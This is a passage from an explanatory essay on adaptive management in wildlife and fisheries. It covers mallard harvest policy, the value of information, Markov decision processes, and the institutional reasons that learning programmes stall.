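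| 2026 | spring 2025 | 6.55 million (main survey area) | 4.2 million | liberal |
| 2027 | spring 2026 | 5.9 million (main survey area) | 4.8 million | liberal expected |

The 2025 mallard count comes from Outdoor News (2025). The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Adaptive Harvest Management 2026 Hunting Season* covers the following season, for which Outdoor News reported liberal frameworks in all four flyways. In September 2026, Ducks Unlimited, a conservation group with many hunters among its members, wrote in its *Waterfowl Season Outlook* that the Service was expected to recommend liberal seasons again for 2027–28.

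Unlike the mid-continent count, the main survey includes Alaska and leaves out the Great Lakes states. In 2024 each of those regions had about half a million mallards, so the two differences roughly cancelled out. If they did so again in 2026, there were about 5.9 million mid-continent mallards. With 4.8 million ponds, the 2025 policy table prescribes a liberal season when there are at least about 5.5 million mallards. Another decline of 11 per cent, the same as the last one, would reduce the population to about 5.25 million, which is in the moderate range.

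Hunters in the Mississippi and Central Flyways have had the liberal option every season from 1998 to 2026. The Service says it has no experience so far with the restrictive and moderate options in their present form, and it describes its learning as passive.

The Service has learned a good deal about one option by repeating it. In 2002 it allowed seasons to open about a week earlier and close about a week later, and expected this to raise the harvest rate of mid-continent mallards by about 15 per cent. After two decades of band recoveries, it estimates the increase at about 4 per cent. Even for this option, the Service warns that a reliable answer would need an experiment with controls, which means choosing some seasons in order to learn from them.

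Repetition has taught it much less about what the other options would do. Suppose that 69 per cent of adult males survive a liberal season, as the single model estimates. If hunting deaths are fully compensatory, 69 per cent would also survive a restrictive season. If they are fully additive, more would. Applying the Service's expected harvest rates gives these yearly survival rates:

| Option | Share killed by hunters | If compensatory | Service's 2024 estimate | If additive |
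|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal | 14% | 69% | 69% | 69% |
| Moderate | 12% | 69% | 70% | 71% |
| Restrictive | 7% | 69% | 73% | 75% |
| Closed | 1% | 69% | 76% | 79% |

The rival explanations give the same prediction in the liberal row, so another liberal season can do little to tell them apart, however good the survey. Harvest rates vary a little between liberal seasons, which helps slightly. The predictions would differ by only two points for a moderate season and by six for a restrictive one, but the policy recommends a restrictive season only when the population is already low.

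The middle column draws on data from 1974 onwards, including the years before the programme, when seasons did differ. The original liberal, moderate and restrictive packages copied the rules of 1979–84, 1985–87 and 1988–93. Those years probably provide much of the model's information about the effect of hunting, but comparisons with older seasons can mislead. For western mallards, the Service compared the fairly strict seasons of 1990–95 with the liberal ones of 2002–07 and found no apparent link between the rules and the harvest rate. It regards this result as unusual and notes that the type of band and the method of estimating how many bands hunters report had changed between the two periods.

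Yearly changes in duck numbers are weak evidence on whether hunting contributed to the decline, because the number of ponds has varied a lot while the hunting rules stayed the same. Duck numbers would mostly follow the ponds from year to year even if hunting steadily reduced the population. Speakers in the Ducks Unlimited outlook stressed that habitat, especially water on the prairies, affects yearly changes far more than current harvests do. They may well be right, and the Service's estimates also point to a strong effect of ponds.

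### Two springs without a survey

The COVID-19 pandemic stopped the main survey in 2020 and 2021. The Service filled the gap with its models, using harvest and band data from those years:

| Spring | Mid-continent mallards | Standard error | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9.73 million | 0.29 million | survey |
| 2020 | 9.19 million | 0.77 million | model |
| 2021 | 8.73 million | 0.74 million | model |
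| 2022 | 7.38 million | 0.24 million | survey |

The model estimates were good enough for setting seasons, but managers couldn't use them to learn which model was right, because a model can't be tested against its own predictions. The weights for the 2022 season still dated from 2019. The stock also fell by almost a quarter between the two surveys, and there are no counts to show when most of the fall happened. Canada postponed its plans to loosen its black duck rules because it lacked data.

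The Atlantic states' representatives in the working group concluded that the long record had let managers set seasons without current data and without being sued, which they thought could otherwise have been close to impossible. They also feared that officials would decide the surveys were unnecessary. That fear had some basis, because the same meeting went through a list of ways to halve the yearly monitoring budget. Representatives of the Mississippi Flyway called the possible loss of monitoring data one of the most worrying problems in waterfowl management. By 2024 the effect of less frequent surveys was among the working group's most urgent research priorities.

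Two missed spring surveys give an idea of what managers would lose by surveying less often to save money. A model with a long record can keep a programme running for a year or two without a survey, but with about three times the survey's error. Surveying every second year would also halve the number of times managers can compare a prediction with a count.

### When the prairie itself changes

Each new count improves the estimates only if the system stays roughly the same. The Service's pond model, for example, assumes that the number of ponds varies around a fixed average of 5.06 million and that about half of any shortfall closes within a year. After a count of 4.2 million in 2025, the model implies about 4.6 million ponds for spring 2026, close to the 4.8 million that crews counted.

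A slow drying of the prairies would be hard to see in such data, because the model's prediction of the number of ponds is typically off by 1.3 million. If the region lost 50,000 ponds a year, it would lose half a million in ten years, well under half the typical error. The model would go on predicting a recovery. Re-estimating the average would lower it, but slowly, because the record would still include many wetter years.

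The policy has the same weakness. If its models are right, following it should produce a long-run average of 7.79 million mid-continent mallards. The stock was 6.61 million in 2024 and has probably fallen since. In a release carried by HuntingLife (2026), Ducks Unlimited's chief scientist, Steve Adair, said mallard numbers were at their lowest in more than 30 years and blamed the dry spring of 2025 for low production. The decline could be a temporary effect of a run of dry years, or the predicted average could be out of date, and a few more surveys will not show which.

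The Atlantic states' representatives have a related worry about the Service's practice of computing the best harvest over an endless future. They have considered a discount rate like the one in Walters and Hilborn's salmon problem, which would make the policy depend less on what the prairies will be like in fifty years but would also put less value on the ducks left for those years. Researchers have begun to compute policies that change over time as the system does, and the working group lists this as very important but not urgent. The Service expects large-scale change to make most of its uncertainties worse, though it believes the present framework can cope. Such change, called non-stationarity, is a hazard for any policy that managers compute, or a program learns, from past records.

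## Choosing actions that also produce knowledge

Each liberal duck season was the best choice given the estimates at the time, but managers learned little from it about what a shorter season would do. To find out, they would sometimes have to choose an option that looks worse now. A small calculation can often show whether to expect the knowledge to make up for that loss.

### A ten-year choice

Suppose the managers of a small fishery choose between two options each year for ten years. Option A yields 10 tonnes a year for certain. Option B is new and equally likely to yield 14 tonnes every year or 4 tonnes every year. Trying it for one year would reveal which.

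Option A is expected to yield 10 tonnes a year and option B 9 tonnes, so managers who always take the option that looks best choose A. They learn nothing about B by using A, so they make the same choice every year. After ten years they have 100 tonnes and no better estimate of B's yield.

Managers who try B first can expect 9 tonnes in the first year. If B yields 14 they keep it, and if it yields 4 they go back to A, so they can expect an average of 12 tonnes in each of the other nine years. The expected total is 9 + 9 × 12 = 117 tonnes.

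It would be better still to know the answer before the first season. The managers would then catch 140 tonnes if B is the good kind and 100 if it isn't, which averages 120. The extra 20 tonnes over staying with A is the expected value of perfect information (EVPI). In general,

EVPI = Σₖ qₖ maxₐ Vₖ(a) − maxₐ Σₖ qₖ Vₖ(a),

where Vₖ(a) is the total that option a yields if system model k is right, and qₖ is the weight on that model. The first term lets managers pick the best option for each model and then averages. The second makes them pick one option for all the models.

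The trial gains 17 of those 20 tonnes. If B is the good kind, the trial loses nothing, because the first year already yields 14 tonnes. If B is the bad kind, the managers catch 4 tonnes that year instead of 10. They lose those 6 tonnes half the time, for an average loss of 3 tonnes, which is the difference between 17 and 20.

The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is the most that any survey or experiment can be worth, and it is zero if no answer would change the decision. It can also show which uncertainty matters. Williams and Johnson (2015), in *Value of information in natural resource management*, report figures for the pink-footed geese that breed on Svalbard, using nine system models that combine three accounts of survival with three of reproduction. Knowing the right model from the start would improve the objective function's score by only about 3 per cent. Settling the survival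 question alone would improve it by 2.2 per cent, and settling reproduction alone by 0.1 per cent, so a researcher who can study only one should study survival. The value of knowing the right model also depends on population size. It is low at small populations, where all nine models call for a low harvest, and highest when the population is near the managers' goal of 60,000.

### Slow, noisy and irreversible trials

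The fishery's trial was quick, clear and harmless. The case for it weakens as those conditions fail:

| What the trial of B is like | Expected total if managers try B first |
|---|---|
| Reveals the answer in one year | 117 |
| Must run for three years | 111 |
| Must run for six years | 102 |
| Must run for seven years | 99 |
| Takes one year, and its verdict is right 80% of the time | 108 |
| Takes one year, and its verdict is right 60% of the time | 99 |
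| Takes one year, but if B is bad the yield stays at 4 whatever managers do | 90 |
| *No trial, option A throughout* | *100* |

A slow trial loses 3 tonnes for each year it runs, so the managers should reject one that takes seven years or more. Discounting lowers that limit. At 5 per cent a year the six-year trial has a net gain of only about 0.2 tonnes, and at 10 per cent it has a net loss. Moore, Hauser and McCarthy (2008), in *How we value the future affects our desire to learn*, found the same pattern for a theoretical harvested population whose rate of recovery from very low numbers was unknown, with active learning bringing little benefit at 5 per cent.

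When a trial is noisy, the managers can't fully trust a good result. If the result is right 80 per cent of the time, B averages 12 tonnes after a favourable one, which is still better than A's 10. If it is right only 60 per cent of the time, B averages 10 tonnes after a favourable result, the same as A, so the trial can't improve the decision and the managers lose a tonne by running it. The table assumes that they stick with their choice after the trial.

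Managers could pay for a bigger trial to average out the noise in its results. Moore, Walker and colleagues (2017), in *Two-step adaptive management for choosing between two management actions*, worked out how much of a fixed budget to spend on such a trial. One of their examples is the choice between sugar water and a fuller dietary supplement for nestlings of the hihi, an endangered New Zealand bird. They weighed the value of the information and the trial's direct benefits against the cost of monitoring and the money no longer available for the winning diet. As the results get noisier, the best share of the budget to spend on the trial rises up to a threshold, then drops straight to zero.

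The last trial in the table permanently damages the stock if B is the bad kind, so the total is 140 tonnes half the time and 40 the other half. Perfect information is still worth 20 tonnes, so the managers have a reason to learn about B, but not by trying it on the whole stock. They could try it in one bay, or look for another fishery that has already tried it. But as Walters warned, a small study can miss effects that appear only at full scale.

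In the simple harvest model of *Experimental or precautionary?* (2008), counting the value of learning could push managers away from experiments. Over short and medium horizons, the best active strategy could be to choose an option with known, moderate benefits over an uncertain one with slightly larger expected benefits. Many writers on adaptive management have assumed that counting the value of learning always encourages experiments.

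### One symbol between passive and active

Analysts usually write such problems as a Markov decision process. It consists of a list of states, a list of options, the probability of moving from one state to another under each option, a reward for each option in each state, and a discount factor. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the option, and not on how the system got there. The value of being in state x is then given by the Bellman equation, after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

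V(x) = maxₐ [ R(x, a) + λ Σ P(x′ | x, a) V(x′) ]

- R(x, a) is this year's reward for taking option a in state x, such as the catch.
- x′ is a state the system might be in next year, and P(x′ | x, a) is the probability of that.
- V(x′) is the value of being in that state if managers choose well from then on. The Σ adds up these values over all the possible next states, each multiplied by its probability.
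- λ, the discount factor, is a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count for less.
- maxₐ picks the option that makes the bracket largest.

Because V appears on both sides of the equation, dynamic programming starts at the final time step, when there are no future rewards to consider. Williams and Brown (2022), in *Partial observability and management of ecological systems*, work through an example of managing a nuisance animal whose population is either low or high, with λ set to 0.9. Managers can leave the animal alone, alter its habitat or trap it. In the final year, the best action for a low population is to leave it alone, which gives a reward of 14.5. The best action for a high population is to alter the habitat, which gives 7.5.

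One year earlier, leaving a low population alone still brings 14.5 at once, but there is a 70 per cent chance that numbers will be high the next year, so its value is 14.5 + 0.9 × (0.3 × 14.5 + 0.7 × 7.5) = 23.1. Altering the habitat brings only 12 at once but has an 80 per cent chance of keeping numbers low. Its value is 12 + 0.9 × (0.8 × 14.5 + 0.2 × 7.5) = 23.8, so it is now the better option. For a high population, trapping becomes better than habitat work for the same reason.

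All this assumes that managers know the probabilities. If they have several system models instead, the state has to include the model weights, q. Williams and Brown (2023), in *Four conservation challenges and a synthesis*, give the equation for active adaptive management:

V(x, q) = maxₐ [ R(x, a, q) + λ Σ P(x′ | x, a, q) V(x′, q′) ]

The rewards and probabilities are now averages over the models. The new symbol q′ stands for the weights that managers will have after they see x′ and apply Bayes' rule. Passive adaptive management uses the same equation with V(x′, q) in place of V(x′, q′), so it calculates future value as if the weights will never change.

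In the fishery, this one symbol changes which action is chosen. In the passive calculation, B yields 9 tonnes in the first year and 90 over the next nine, with the weights still even, for a total of 99. A scores 100, so A is chosen. The active calculation also gives B 9 tonnes in the first year, but it then shifts the weights to one model or the other. The remaining nine years are worth either 126 or 90 tonnes, an average of 108, so B scores 117 and is chosen instead.

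Passive managers still learn, because they update the weights after each survey and compute a new policy, as the duck managers did, but they never choose an option in order to learn from it. *Large-Scale Management Experiments and Learning by Doing* (Walters and Holling, 1990) uses an older, stricter definition, in which passive managers build a single best model from past data and act as if it were correct. Walters and Holling objected that the passive approach tends to mix up the effects of management with those of the environment, and that it can miss a better option when the right and wrong models predict the same thing under the current policy. The duck managers and the fishery that stays with A face the second problem.

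Passive calculations ignore the value of what an action would teach managers, and how much they lose by doing so varies a lot. Johnson, Fackler and colleagues, several of whom worked on the mallard policy, found in *State-Dependent Resource Harvesting with Lagged Information about System States* (2016) that passive calculations often score only slightly below active ones. That is somewhat reassuring about mallard management, but the result depends on how good the set of models is.

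*Value of sample information in dynamic, structurally uncertain resource systems* (Williams and Johnson, 2018) gives an example at the other extreme. Managers in Florida burn scrub to keep it at the height that a threatened bird, the scrub-jay, needs. An intensive burn costs more than a routine one, and they don't know whether it works better. In the scrub that is hardest to burn, the best active policy can call for an intensive burn even if managers think there is only a 0.2 per cent chance that it works better.

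### Why the computation grows

Dynamic programming greatly reduces the calculation needed. A ten-year plan for the nuisance animal assigns one of three options to each of two states in each year, which gives about 3.5 billion possible plans. Working backwards requires calculating only 60 scores.

Each new variable still multiplies the number of states, so fifty classes of duck numbers and ten classes of pond numbers make 500. Model weights are variables too. If managers round each weight to the nearest hundredth, two models have 101 possible sets of weights, three have 5,151 and four have 176,851. With four models, the 500 states become about 88 million, and for each one the computer has to score every option against every state that might follow. *Human judgment vs. theoretical models for the management of ecological resources* (2016) repeats the usual explanation that passive methods dominate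 theoretical work because active ones are mostly infeasible to compute.

So far the managers have known the state exactly, but real surveys only estimate it, and a policy that ignores the difference can do harm. Williams and Brown give the example of the Argentine hake, a fish whose stock collapsed under harvest rules that treated the estimates as exact. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) replaces the state with a belief state, which is a probability for each state the system might be in. Managers update the belief state by Bayes' rule after each survey, and the policy assigns an option to each belief state instead of each state. Adaptive management is a special case of a POMDP in which managers can observe the resource's state but don't know which model is right.

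Beliefs vary continuously, so a program cannot list them all. Exact methods work because, over a fixed number of years, the best policy divides the beliefs into a finite number of regions, with one plan for each. The number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of years.

Nicol and Chadès (2012), in *Which States Matter?*, ran into this limit with the sea otters of Washington state, which oil spills threaten. Managers could make spills rarer, reduce the damage from spills, bring in 50 otters, do nothing, or pay for closer monitoring. A program reduced the possible population sizes to the 13 classes that mattered for the decision. Even then, Nicol and Chadès could solve the problem exactly for a period of only six years and used an approximate method for longer periods.

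The approximate policy is easy to follow. Managers bring in otters until repeated surveys suggest a large population, then switch to limiting spill damage, and pay for monitoring only when the surveys conflict. In the long run, this policy did no better than one that treated every count as accurate. The otters recover quickly, and a miscount matters only near 497 animals, where the best option changes. Nicol and Chadès caution that this result won't hold for every species, and that more threatened populations have benefited from the fuller method.

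For bigger problems, managers have to accept an approximate policy, as they do for the horseshoe crabs of Delaware Bay, or use reinforcement learning to search for a policy by trial and error in simulation.

### Golden eagles and hikers

Managers at Denali don't know how much hikers disturb nesting eagles. In *Efficient Use of Information in Adaptive Management*, Fackler, Pacifici and colleagues (2014) solved the active adaptive management version of this problem for the 25 nest sites that hikers can reach. In their model, the park learns in May how many sites eagles occupy, then decides how many of those to close before hikers arrive in June. In an earlier model, the park had to choose the winter before, without knowing where the eagles would be.

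The objective function rises with the number of nests that raise young and with the number of sites left open, and λ is 0.98.

The three system models differ in how often a nest succeeds when hikers have access to it:

| System model | Nests that succeed, site closed | Nests that succeed, site open | Open sites that eagles occupy again next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | 45.4% | 45.4% | 94.9% |
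| Moderate disturbance | 45.4% | 40.5% | 94.9% |
| Strong disturbance | 45.4% | 31.3% | 94.7% |

The last column explains the main result. It follows from two of their estimates, that eagles return to 95.7 per cent of sites after a successful nest and 94.3 per cent after a failed one. Adaptive management usually updates the weights from the state alone, which here is next year's count of occupied sites. With 20 occupied sites, all open, the first and last models both predict that eagles will return to about 19 of them, but the first predicts 9.1 successful nests and the last predicts 6.3.

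Fackler and colleagues simulated 10,000 runs of 100 years, starting with equal weights on the competing models and 20 occupied sites. When the managers updated the weights from occupancy alone, they learned practically nothing in a century. When they also used nest success and recorded which nests were in open sites, the weight moved towards the true model faster than with any other data tested.

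The choice of data also changed the active policy. With occupancy data alone, the active and passive policies were almost identical, because the managers would have learned nothing from any option. With nest success data, the active policy closed fewer sites than the passive one, because managers can observe the effect of hikers only at open sites. When Fackler and colleagues assumed that the success rate at open sites was known and the rate at closed sites was not, the active policy closed more.

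They also tried a cheaper kind of data, the total number of successful nests without a record of which sites were open. The best way to learn from that total is to close either all the occupied sites or none, so that it is clear whether the nests were at open or closed sites. The objective function fell by less than half a per cent, but managers might well reject switching between such extremes.

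Using nest success produced modest gains, raising the objective function by a little over 4 per cent at most. The largest gain came when the weight was split between no disturbance and strong disturbance, with little on the moderate model, a combination that Fackler and colleagues consider unlikely. These results come from simulations that held hare numbers, which affect how many nests succeed, at their average. Still, the point about data is hard to dispute because it follows from the table. A programme can run for decades and learn nothing because it counts the wrong thing, and counting nests is a much less drastic remedy than a bolder experiment.

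### Objections to deliberate experiments

An experiment might harm a threatened species, and Fackler and colleagues point out that the law may forbid the experiment even if the species would eventually benefit. They argue that in active adaptive management, managers weigh conservation and learning together each time they choose an action, so they don't need a separate experiment before management starts.

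A study of Tasmanian devils shows how far that reply goes. A contagious facial cancer is killing the devils, and nobody knew how long an infected animal looks healthy. McDonald-Madden, Probert and colleagues (2010), in *Active adaptive conservation of threatened species in the face of uncertainty*, asked experts to estimate the yearly growth of an isolated population under three system models (1.00 means no change):

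| Option | Disease will not progress | Short latent period | Long latent period | Average on starting weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove no devils | 1.20 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.903 |
| Remove visibly sick devils | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.95 | 1.012 |
| Remove all adults | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.010 |

The three models started with weights of 1, 60 and 39 per cent. Under these weights, removing the sick animals and removing every adult are almost tied. But managers would learn nothing about which model is right by removing every adult, because all three predict the same growth. Their predictions differ if managers remove the sick animals. That is also the best option, so learning does not require accepting a worse expected outcome for the devils. Knowing the right model would raise expected growth from 1.012 to 1.036.

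If managers thought the disease might well be harmless, the best active policy could be to do nothing for a while, because the models disagree so sharply about what would happen. Few agencies could defend that in public. McDonald-Madden and colleagues concede a more serious problem: their objective function rewards growth and not survival, so managers could lose the population while they learn if learning is slow. Even under the best active policy, managers at a single site ended up removing all adults in about a quarter of the simulated runs in which the latent period was actually short, and so got no more evidence.

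With a second site, managers could take a different option at each, which limits the damage if one model is wrong and speeds up learning. When the disease was harmless, they needed about 13 years to become 70 per cent sure of that with one site, and about seven years with two.

In commercial fisheries the dispute is usually about who pays. Walters and Holling describe a recurring "battle of the models", in which some scientists want to cut the harvest to let a stock grow and others defend the current harvest. The current harvest usually wins because it seems proven and costs the fishermen nothing. As Walters had argued for the salmon, managers can find out whether a larger stock yields more only by letting the stock grow, so he and Holling suggest comparing the two options in a table. Suppose keeping the current harvest is worth 1.0 whichever side is right, while rebuilding the stock is worth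 0.5 if the current harvest is already best and 2.0 if it isn't. Rebuilding then has the higher expected value unless managers are more than two-thirds sure that the current harvest is best. By 1990 the managers of the Fraser River sockeye had adopted an active approach of this kind, and analyses had put the gain from a larger stock at up to half a billion dollars.

But the average doesn't show when the gains come or who gets them. A crew with a loan on its boat has to get through the lean years first, and the larger catches may go to other people. Walters and Holling think that a public official, who represents many interests, can't easily justify looking only at the worst outcome. They also admit that decision theorists have no accepted way to combine such figures into the best public policy. The table is useful for showing what people disagree about and for getting them to look for a cheaper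 experiment.

According to Walters and Holling, the best choice in a single system is usually either to ignore the uncertainty or to make a fairly dramatic change, because a small change sacrifices some value and its effect is lost in the noise. With similar units, such as a set of lakes, managers can instead vary how many get the new policy. In Walters and Holling's example, a new policy on any lake is worth either 0.5 or 1.2, against 1.0 for the old one. If managers had to treat all ten lakes alike and could not learn, they should adopt the new policy only if the chance of failure is below two in seven (29 per cent). If they can learn and vary the number of lakes, they should try it on all ten up to a chance of failure of about 45 per cent, and on fewer and fewer above that. If the same weather affects all the lakes, they should try it on fewer.

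Even a well-funded experiment can leave the cause of its results in dispute. In 1974 Canada began a $300 million programme to increase its salmon, and the experimental first phase invested mainly in hatcheries. The hatchery fish survived well at sea for some years and then very badly. The programme's biologists blamed a warmer ocean. When Walters and a colleague showed that wild salmon in the same waters had not declined consistently, defenders of the hatcheries replied that hatchery fish might be more sensitive to warm water. To test that, the programme would have had to open hatcheries at different times and check whether fish from each one survived well at first and then badly, which would have taken at least 25 years. Walters and Holling call this a staircase design, and admit that it needs more sites than most field studies can include.

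All these calculations also assume that one of the system models is roughly right. In the fishery simulations of *The Forecast Trap* (2022), managers started with most of the weight on one model, and a single update moved nearly all of it to another that fitted the new data better. Catches and fish stocks both ended up lower than if the managers had never updated the weights. The same happened with 42 candidate models. The model that best fits the counts may not lead to the best harvest, so managers should also check whether catches and stocks are improving as the weights change.

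## Why many programmes do not complete the cycle

The calculations in the last section assume that managers act, measure the result, update their models and choose again, many times. Most programmes that researchers have examined stopped well short of that. The obstacles were mostly money, authority and conflicting interests, so there is a limit to how much a better decision tool could do.

### Counting the finished programmes

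Walters (1997), in *Challenges in adaptive management of riparian and coastal ecosystems*, reviewed 25 planning exercises for rivers and coasts that he had taken part in over 20 years. Seven led to large management experiments, and he thought only two of those had adequate controls and replication. In two more, nobody could find an experiment that was practical to run. The remaining 16 either vanished or got stuck refining their models. These are one expert's cases, from large and contested ecosystems, so they don't give a general failure rate. Walters also used "adaptive management" and "experimental management" as synonyms, so he might not have counted a programme that learns passively, as the duck programme does.

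Westgate, Likens and Lindenmayer (2013), in *Adaptive management of biological systems*, searched the scientific literature in October 2011 and narrowed the results step by step:

| What they counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Articles on ecology, fisheries, forestry or conservation that matched the search | 1,336 |
| Articles that emphasised adaptive management, which they read | 316 |
| Articles that claimed to carry it out | 61 |
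| Separate projects in those articles | 54 |
| Projects with quantitative results | 27 |
| Projects that compared results with a conceptual model | 13 |

The first row is a poor baseline, because many of those articles discuss theory or mention the term in passing. It is fairer to use the 54 projects, of which 13, about a quarter, qualified. (The article's abstract describes the 13 differently, as the projects with published monitoring data.) Some of the 13 are still weak cases. Westgate and colleagues credit only five with both regular monitoring and a change of practice in response to it: US waterfowl, the hihi on a New Zealand island, sand-mined land in Australia, sika deer in Japan and farm conservation schemes in the UK. Three of the 13 ran for more than ten years by the durations they list, although their text says four.

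Managers don't always write up their work for journals, so the true number is probably higher. Another 58 articles described projects that were still being set up, some of which may have finished since. The review also can't show why projects stop, because researchers rarely publish accounts of projects they abandoned.

*Judging Adaptive Management Practices of U.S. Agencies* (Fischman and Ruhl, 2016) found that agencies often practise "AM-lite", in which managers promise to learn but leave out the steps that would let them do so. Its evidence was 53 court decisions, according to Indiana University's *Study cites gap between theory and practice in natural resource management* (2015). Plans that end up in court are probably more contested than most, so this isn't a representative sample.

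More recent work agrees with the older reviews but adds no new count. *Climate adaptation in the Colorado Plateau region* (2025), a study of a related subject, found that managers there mostly kept to their usual practices, chiefly because of federal policies and existing priorities. In the 2026 preprint *Governing for Learning*, Johnson and Pine argue from experience that the failures are predictable because agencies reward stability and compliance. They think even the duck programme has gone only part of the way. Its managers update their models and have questioned their objective, since hunters may care more about taking part than about the size of the harvest, but separate authorities still run the harvest and habitat programmes.

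Some programmes should never have been called adaptive. Williams and colleagues note that many people think they already practise adaptive management because they monitor something. Johnson and Pine want agencies to answer screening questions like the Interior Department's in writing, and a senior manager to sign the answers, before they call a programme adaptive.

### Models in place of experiments

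In seven of Walters's cases, the agencies followed the planning workshop with years of data gathering and increasingly complex simulation. One agency representative called the workshop's models "toy models" that "real models" should eventually replace. Walters thought this was a mistake, because a more detailed model has more quantities that nobody has measured well. Fish models multiply survival rates from egg to fry to juvenile, so setting one rate at twice its true value doubles the predicted number of young fish.

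His main objection was that several models can fit the past equally well and still predict different results for a new policy, as his two salmon curves did. The lake trout of the Great Lakes collapsed after fishing and the invasive sea lamprey had both increased sharply at about the same time. The historical record can't separate the two causes, however detailed the model, and managers need to know which one mattered more before they spend money on lamprey control.

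A better tool could make this problem worse, because it gives an agency a respectable reason to wait for the next version. But models can rule out explanations cheaply. On the Kootenai River, which flows through Montana, Idaho and British Columbia, white sturgeon stopped producing enough young after Libby Dam was built. Walters and a colleague found that the failure would have come many years earlier if the loss of backwaters had caused it, and several years later if a loss of nutrients had. Lower summer flows did fit the timing. That result could save managers from paying for fertiliser or backwater restoration for the sturgeon. They would still have to change the flows to find out whether the remaining explanation is right.

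### Monitoring money and late results

Agencies can get money to write a plan more easily than to carry it out. Fischman told Indiana University that adaptive management isn't more expensive, but "does require a steady stream of funding for monitoring", which agencies usually lack. Williams and colleagues write that many managers see monitoring as taking money away from conservation itself.

Costs rise quickly in a proper experiment because managers have to measure several sites under different treatments. They also have to measure more things when the aim is a healthy ecosystem and not just a large fish stock. Walters saw agencies respond by shrinking the experiment, but he preferred cheaper ways to collect data. In British Columbia, researchers paid the owners of fishing lodges to record catches, fish sizes and tags on more than a dozen experimental lakes. Walters warned that local observers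 may report carelessly or dishonestly. He also suggested automatic counters, video and satellites, though he cautioned that they cost more at the start.

Better tools can make each survey cheaper, but they don't provide a yearly budget, and an agency may treat the saving as a reason to cut the budget further. Even the duck programme's managers have considered halving theirs.

Late results are partly a technical problem. Software can shorten the delay when samples wait months for processing, but it can't make the animals respond faster. According to Walters, the populations that managers care about seldom respond fully in less than a decade or two, while today's users bear the cost of the experiment immediately. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, a benefit that arrives in 20 years counts for only about 55 per cent of its value. Walters found that experiments seldom look worthwhile at that rate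 or above. He thought the best reply was ethical, since societies already restrain fishing and buy parkland for future generations.

### When people leave

Johnson and Pine say that most successful projects have depended on a "champion", usually a persistent and trusted person who understands both the models and the people involved. A programme that depends on one person can stall when that person leaves. Suppose the trout lake's biologist retires after the closure, and her successor finds a count of 7,800 fish but no record of what either model predicted. If the angling club asks him to reopen the lake, he has no good reason to refuse.

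Their first remedy is a decision record that staff update in every cycle with the objectives, models, monitoring plans, actions and results, and the reasons for any change. The second is a permanent post for a decision analyst, who has no policy of their own to promote and keeps scientists, managers and interest groups working on the same problem. They warn that without this post, researchers tend to take on the role informally and may bring their own agendas.

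A decision tool could help a lot with keeping the record, because the record is easy to store and search, and the tool could block a new catch limit until someone enters the predictions. It is a weaker substitute for the champion, because it can't win the trust of a power company and a fishing club that dislike each other. It also can't stop new political leaders from overriding the agreed rules, which Johnson and Pine list among the main dangers.

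### No rule that obliges anyone to act

A programme can have money, data and experienced staff and still never change a decision. Managers of the trout lake might promise to "consider further measures if the stock declines". They could then watch the stock fall for years without breaking that promise. A plan to close the lake in any year when the survey finds fewer than 6,000 trout would commit them to a specific action.

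Judges have rejected plans that did not specify when or how the agency would respond to new information. The Indiana University summary gives three examples. A plan for irrigation systems in California's Central Valley had no thresholds that would trigger more protection if an endangered fish lost too much habitat. A proposal to take the grizzly bear off the list of protected species relied on vague procedures for responding to a decline in its food. A judge also criticised vague promises about the dams on the Columbia River. The Environmental Defense Fund (2018) concluded in a memorandum on the case law that courts tend to uphold plans that specify how the agency will monitor, which thresholds will make it consider acting, and what it will then do.

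Software can help choose a threshold, monitor the data and send a warning when the count crosses it. But an official with the authority has to commit the agency to acting in advance, and has reasons not to. As Walters put it, inaction can be the rational choice. Acting brings immediate complaints and the risk of public failure, while a delay may last until the fish recover by themselves or someone else has the job. An agency may also reject a computed recommendation, as managers on Delaware Bay did with a recommended harvest.

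Officials may also want a single confident forecast. Managers on the Colorado River below Glen Canyon Dam fear an invasion of smallmouth bass, which prey on native fish. Johnson and Pine expect agencies in that position to ask how bad the invasion will be and which measure will stop it, but would prefer that managers write down rival explanations and decide beforehand how each result would change their response. A forecasting tool could support either approach, depending on which question the agency chooses to ask.

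### Users who would pay for the experiment

Experiments leave some people worse off, and those people usually know who they are. Walters estimated that restoring seasonal floods on rivers such as the Colorado would cost several million dollars a year in lost electricity for each dam. Releasing fewer hatchery salmon off British Columbia as a test would cost fishermen between $10 million and $100 million a year.

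He thought some of these objections ignored the cost of carrying on as before. Power plants on the Hudson River draw in fish larvae with their cooling water, and environmental groups wanted cooling towers that could cost $1 billion. Even a 10 per cent chance of having to build them gave the plants an expected cost of $100 million. It would have been worth spending several million dollars a year on an experiment in which nuclear plants shut down for refuelling in the same years, to learn whether fewer larvae died and whether that mattered. However, nobody has an objective way to estimate the 10 per cent. In other cases the objectors are right. To separate the effects of fishing on Pacific halibut from those of the environment, managers would have to let heavy fishing continue while the stock declined.

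Conservationists oppose experiments too. Environmental groups in Australia fought a plan to test the effects of fishing on the Great Barrier Reef, arguing that managers should close more reefs and use computer models to study fishing. Helping one species can also harm another. Higher spring flows on the Kootenai might help the sturgeon but would harm a popular rainbow trout fishery that developed below the dam. Walters feared that managers would compromise on a modest flood that would spoil the trout's spawning but be too small to help the sturgeon.

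A decision tool can sometimes find a cheaper experiment. Dam operators on the Columbia gave up more than $40 million a year in electricity to send more water downstream in spring for young salmon. They did this every year while ocean conditions, hatcheries and habitat were also changing, so they could learn little about whether it worked. Walters proposed switching the extra water on and off in two-year blocks, which would have cost less and let them learn more. He blamed the missed chance partly on agencies' belief that they must appear certain. The advantage of his design is clear without software. Compensation for people who lose income would have to come from a budget, and the choice between trout and sturgeon is a question of values.

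### Final decisions and continual adjustment

US procedures concentrate the public's influence on the moment when an agency makes its decision. Agencies generally make rules by publishing a proposal, inviting comments and then issuing a final version with reasons. Opponents can challenge the final rule in court, where a judge examines whether the agency followed the law and explained itself. The Environmental Law Institute's *Irreconcilable Differences or Comfortably Compatible?* (2022) points out that agencies must also assess the environmental effects of many projects before they start, even when nobody can predict those effects well.

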